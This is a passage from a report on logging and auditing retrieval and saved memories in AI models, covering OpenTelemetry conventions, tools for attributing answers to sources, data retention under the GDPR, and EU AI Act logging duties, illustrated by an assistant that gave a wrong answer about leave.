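Operators can record what their systems do in the common formats published by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. A span records one operation, such as a search or a call to a model, and a trace links the spans from one request. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry added a span for retrieval in version 1.40 of its conventions.

The table shows how an April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treats the records needed for the leave incident.

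| Information | Treatment in the conventions |
|---|---|
| Search query | Optional, off by default |
| Identifiers and scores of retrieved documents | Optional, off by default |
| Full prompt and answer | Optional, off by default |
| Model requested and model that answered | Recorded when available |
| Temperature and similar settings | Recommended |
| Index version | No dedicated field |
| Candidates below the cutoff | No dedicated field |
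| Reranker's scores | No dedicated field |

With the default settings, the shop would know that a search had taken place but not the query or which documents came back. Turning on the document field might not be enough, because that field requires only an identifier and a score for each document, and an identifier such as "leave-policy" would be the same before and after 1 April. The shop would have to put the version in the identifier.

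Software can add its own fields. The tracing tool described in TruLens' *Semantic Conventions*, for example, uses OpenTelemetry's names where they exist and adds its own for everything else. Custom fields make logs harder to move between products, but for now a full retrieval record needs some.

The standard may also change. According to the software company TrueFoundry, the separate repository for OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* was still marked as in development and had no official release as of 21 August 2026. Operators should therefore record which version of the format each log uses, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends.

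### Where a saved memory came from

An operator has to record a memory's origin when the system creates the memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, argues that without this record, an auditor can inspect only the memory's current value and has to guess how it affected an earlier action. The survey counts 88 works on auditing how agents used their stored information and calls this research sparse and shallow. *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (2026) also recommends recording each memory's source, time, use and effects, so that people can separate useful experience from polluted memory.

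Useful metadata for the note about ten days would include the conversation it came from, the date, the speaker, the policy version it relied on, and every later edit. The policy version is probably the most valuable, because it would let the shop find and review every note based on the old policy when the new one took effect.

Latitude's *Memory* describes a commercial product that keeps such a history. The product receives OpenTelemetry records whenever an agent creates, updates, deletes or searches for a memory. It saves the full text of each version, displays the differences, and links every change to the session that caused it. It also lists every search that returned the memory, so the shop could find other employees whose answers might have been affected. If the agent's software doesn't send the text, the history shows that a memory changed but not what the change was.

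A note can link to a session that doesn't support it, as with Liu and Zhao's unsupported notes. A record that a note was retrieved also doesn't show that it influenced the answer, but *Always-On Agents* cites a 2023 system that lets users edit a memory and see how the agent's behaviour changes.

### Choosing a tool

The right tool depends on the question and on what the investigator can access. An employee can open a cited document and read any saved notes that the assistant displays. The operator can also read the logs and change the prompt, even if the model runs on another company's servers. Only someone with the model's weights can intervene in its calculations.

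| Question | Tool | Access needed | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cited passage support the claim? | Reading the source, or an entailment checker | User | Whether the model used the passage |
| Was the right document available? | Index snapshot | Operator | Why the search missed it |
| Why did one passage outrank another? | Saved scores, SPLADE's word weights, or a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings | Operator who controls the retriever | Whether the passage affected the answer |
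| Does removing or replacing a passage visibly change the answer? | CUE-R | Operator with an API | Small changes in probability |
| How much did each passage raise the answer's probability? | ContextCite | Holder of the weights, or an operator whose API returns the probability of a chosen answer | Whether the model would have known the answer anyway |
| Does the model follow the text or its training when they conflict? | Counterfactual value substitution | Operator with an API | Which one it relies on when they agree |
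| How did the model copy or cite a passage? | Attention knockout or activation patching | Holder of the weights | Whether the same components matter for other prompts |
| Did a note lose its speaker or its doubt? | Kwon's comparison of notes with their sources | Operator who kept the original conversation | Doubt expressed in words that the software doesn't recognise |
| What does a latent memory contain? | Probes or a natural language autoencoder | Holder of the weights | Information that the probe or the description misses |

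The shop could do most of the investigation into the leave incident with its own logs and an ordinary API. It could also give employees more information for checking answers. If the citation had read "Leave policy, in force until 31 March", the employee might have noticed the mistake immediately. Displaying the saved note beside the answer would have helped too.

### Keeping records and deleting them

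An employee asking about leave may mention a pregnancy, an illness or a death in the family. OpenTelemetry warns that prompts and answers are likely to contain personal information. An earlier version of its standard, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any software that could capture prompts to let operators turn capture off, partly for privacy. TrueFoundry notes that the standard describes how to record such text but lets the operator decide whether to capture it and how long to keep it.

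One compromise is to store the text of a model's inputs and outputs apart from the main trace, using the optional record that OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* provide. An operator could then delete this text after 30 days and keep document identifiers, scores and version numbers for longer.

Keeping identifiers and scores after deleting the text works better for retrieval than for memory. The shop can keep its old leave policies without storing anything personal, so even after deleting the employee's question, it could use the identifiers and scores to tell a stale index from a ranking error. A saved note is usually about a person, and once the shop deletes its text, nobody can tell from the identifier that the note said "ten".

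Deleting a memory can also require finding many copies of it. The text may survive in old versions of the note, in prompts that included it, and in other notes that the system merged with it. The note's embedding may also preserve some of the content. Saving every version is useful in an investigation, but it gives the operator another place to delete from.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends distinguishing evidence that the operator withheld under a policy from evidence that the system never captured. A marker such as "one memory removed at the user's request" would show an investigator that the prompt was incomplete. The marker shouldn't describe the memory's subject, because "medical note removed" would disclose part of the memory.

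The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. Exceptions include data that an organisation needs for legal claims or has a legal duty to keep. The EU's AI Act doesn't override the GDPR, so a company still has to justify how much personal text it keeps, and for how long.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act's Annex III lists employment as one of its areas, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. An assistant that only explains the leave policy probably isn't high-risk, but one that approves or refuses employees' requests might be. The shop's customer assistant almost certainly isn't. Many systems that use retrieval or memory will therefore have no logging duty under these rules.

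The main duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after its release, and to the using organisation's own monitoring of its operation.

Article 12 doesn't mention retrieved passages, embeddings or saved memories. Its closest rule covers remote biometric identification, where the log must include the reference database the system checked and the input data that led to a match. No similar list applies to a text assistant.

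*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the Act's duties presuppose a record of retrieval. That goes further than the text of Article 12, though it is a reasonable reading for some systems. If an assistant refused leave because of a retrieved policy, the risk would be hard to trace without knowing which policy was retrieved. The case for requiring records of near misses and reranker scores is weaker. The appliedAI Institute's compliance guidance recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and users' changes, but it is not part of the law.

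The Act also requires technical documentation, which should cover a system's algorithms, data and testing, according to a recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm. That could include the design of the retriever, but not what it returned for a particular employee.

Under Articles 19 and 26, the company that provides a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for the leave incident, because an employee who received the wrong answer in April might not discover the error until January, when they tried to use the extra days.

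These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether replacing an embedding model or adding persistent memory would count as a significant change.

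Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when an organisation uses the output of most kinds of Annex III system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

If the shop's assistant refused a leave request, the main elements of the decision would plausibly include the policy it applied. Article 86 doesn't specify which passages or memories an explanation must mention, and it doesn't require the organisation to measure their influence. An organisation that relied on the model's citations could give an explanation that sounded complete but was wrong.

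Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the 2026 regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right before December 2027.

The regulation also gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, power to order companies to explain their AI systems and to keep data needed to check compliance. This power mostly covers systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as with ChatGPT and Claude, and it isn't limited to high-risk uses. An order could cover retrieval and memory logs that a company still has, but it couldn't recover logs the company never kept.
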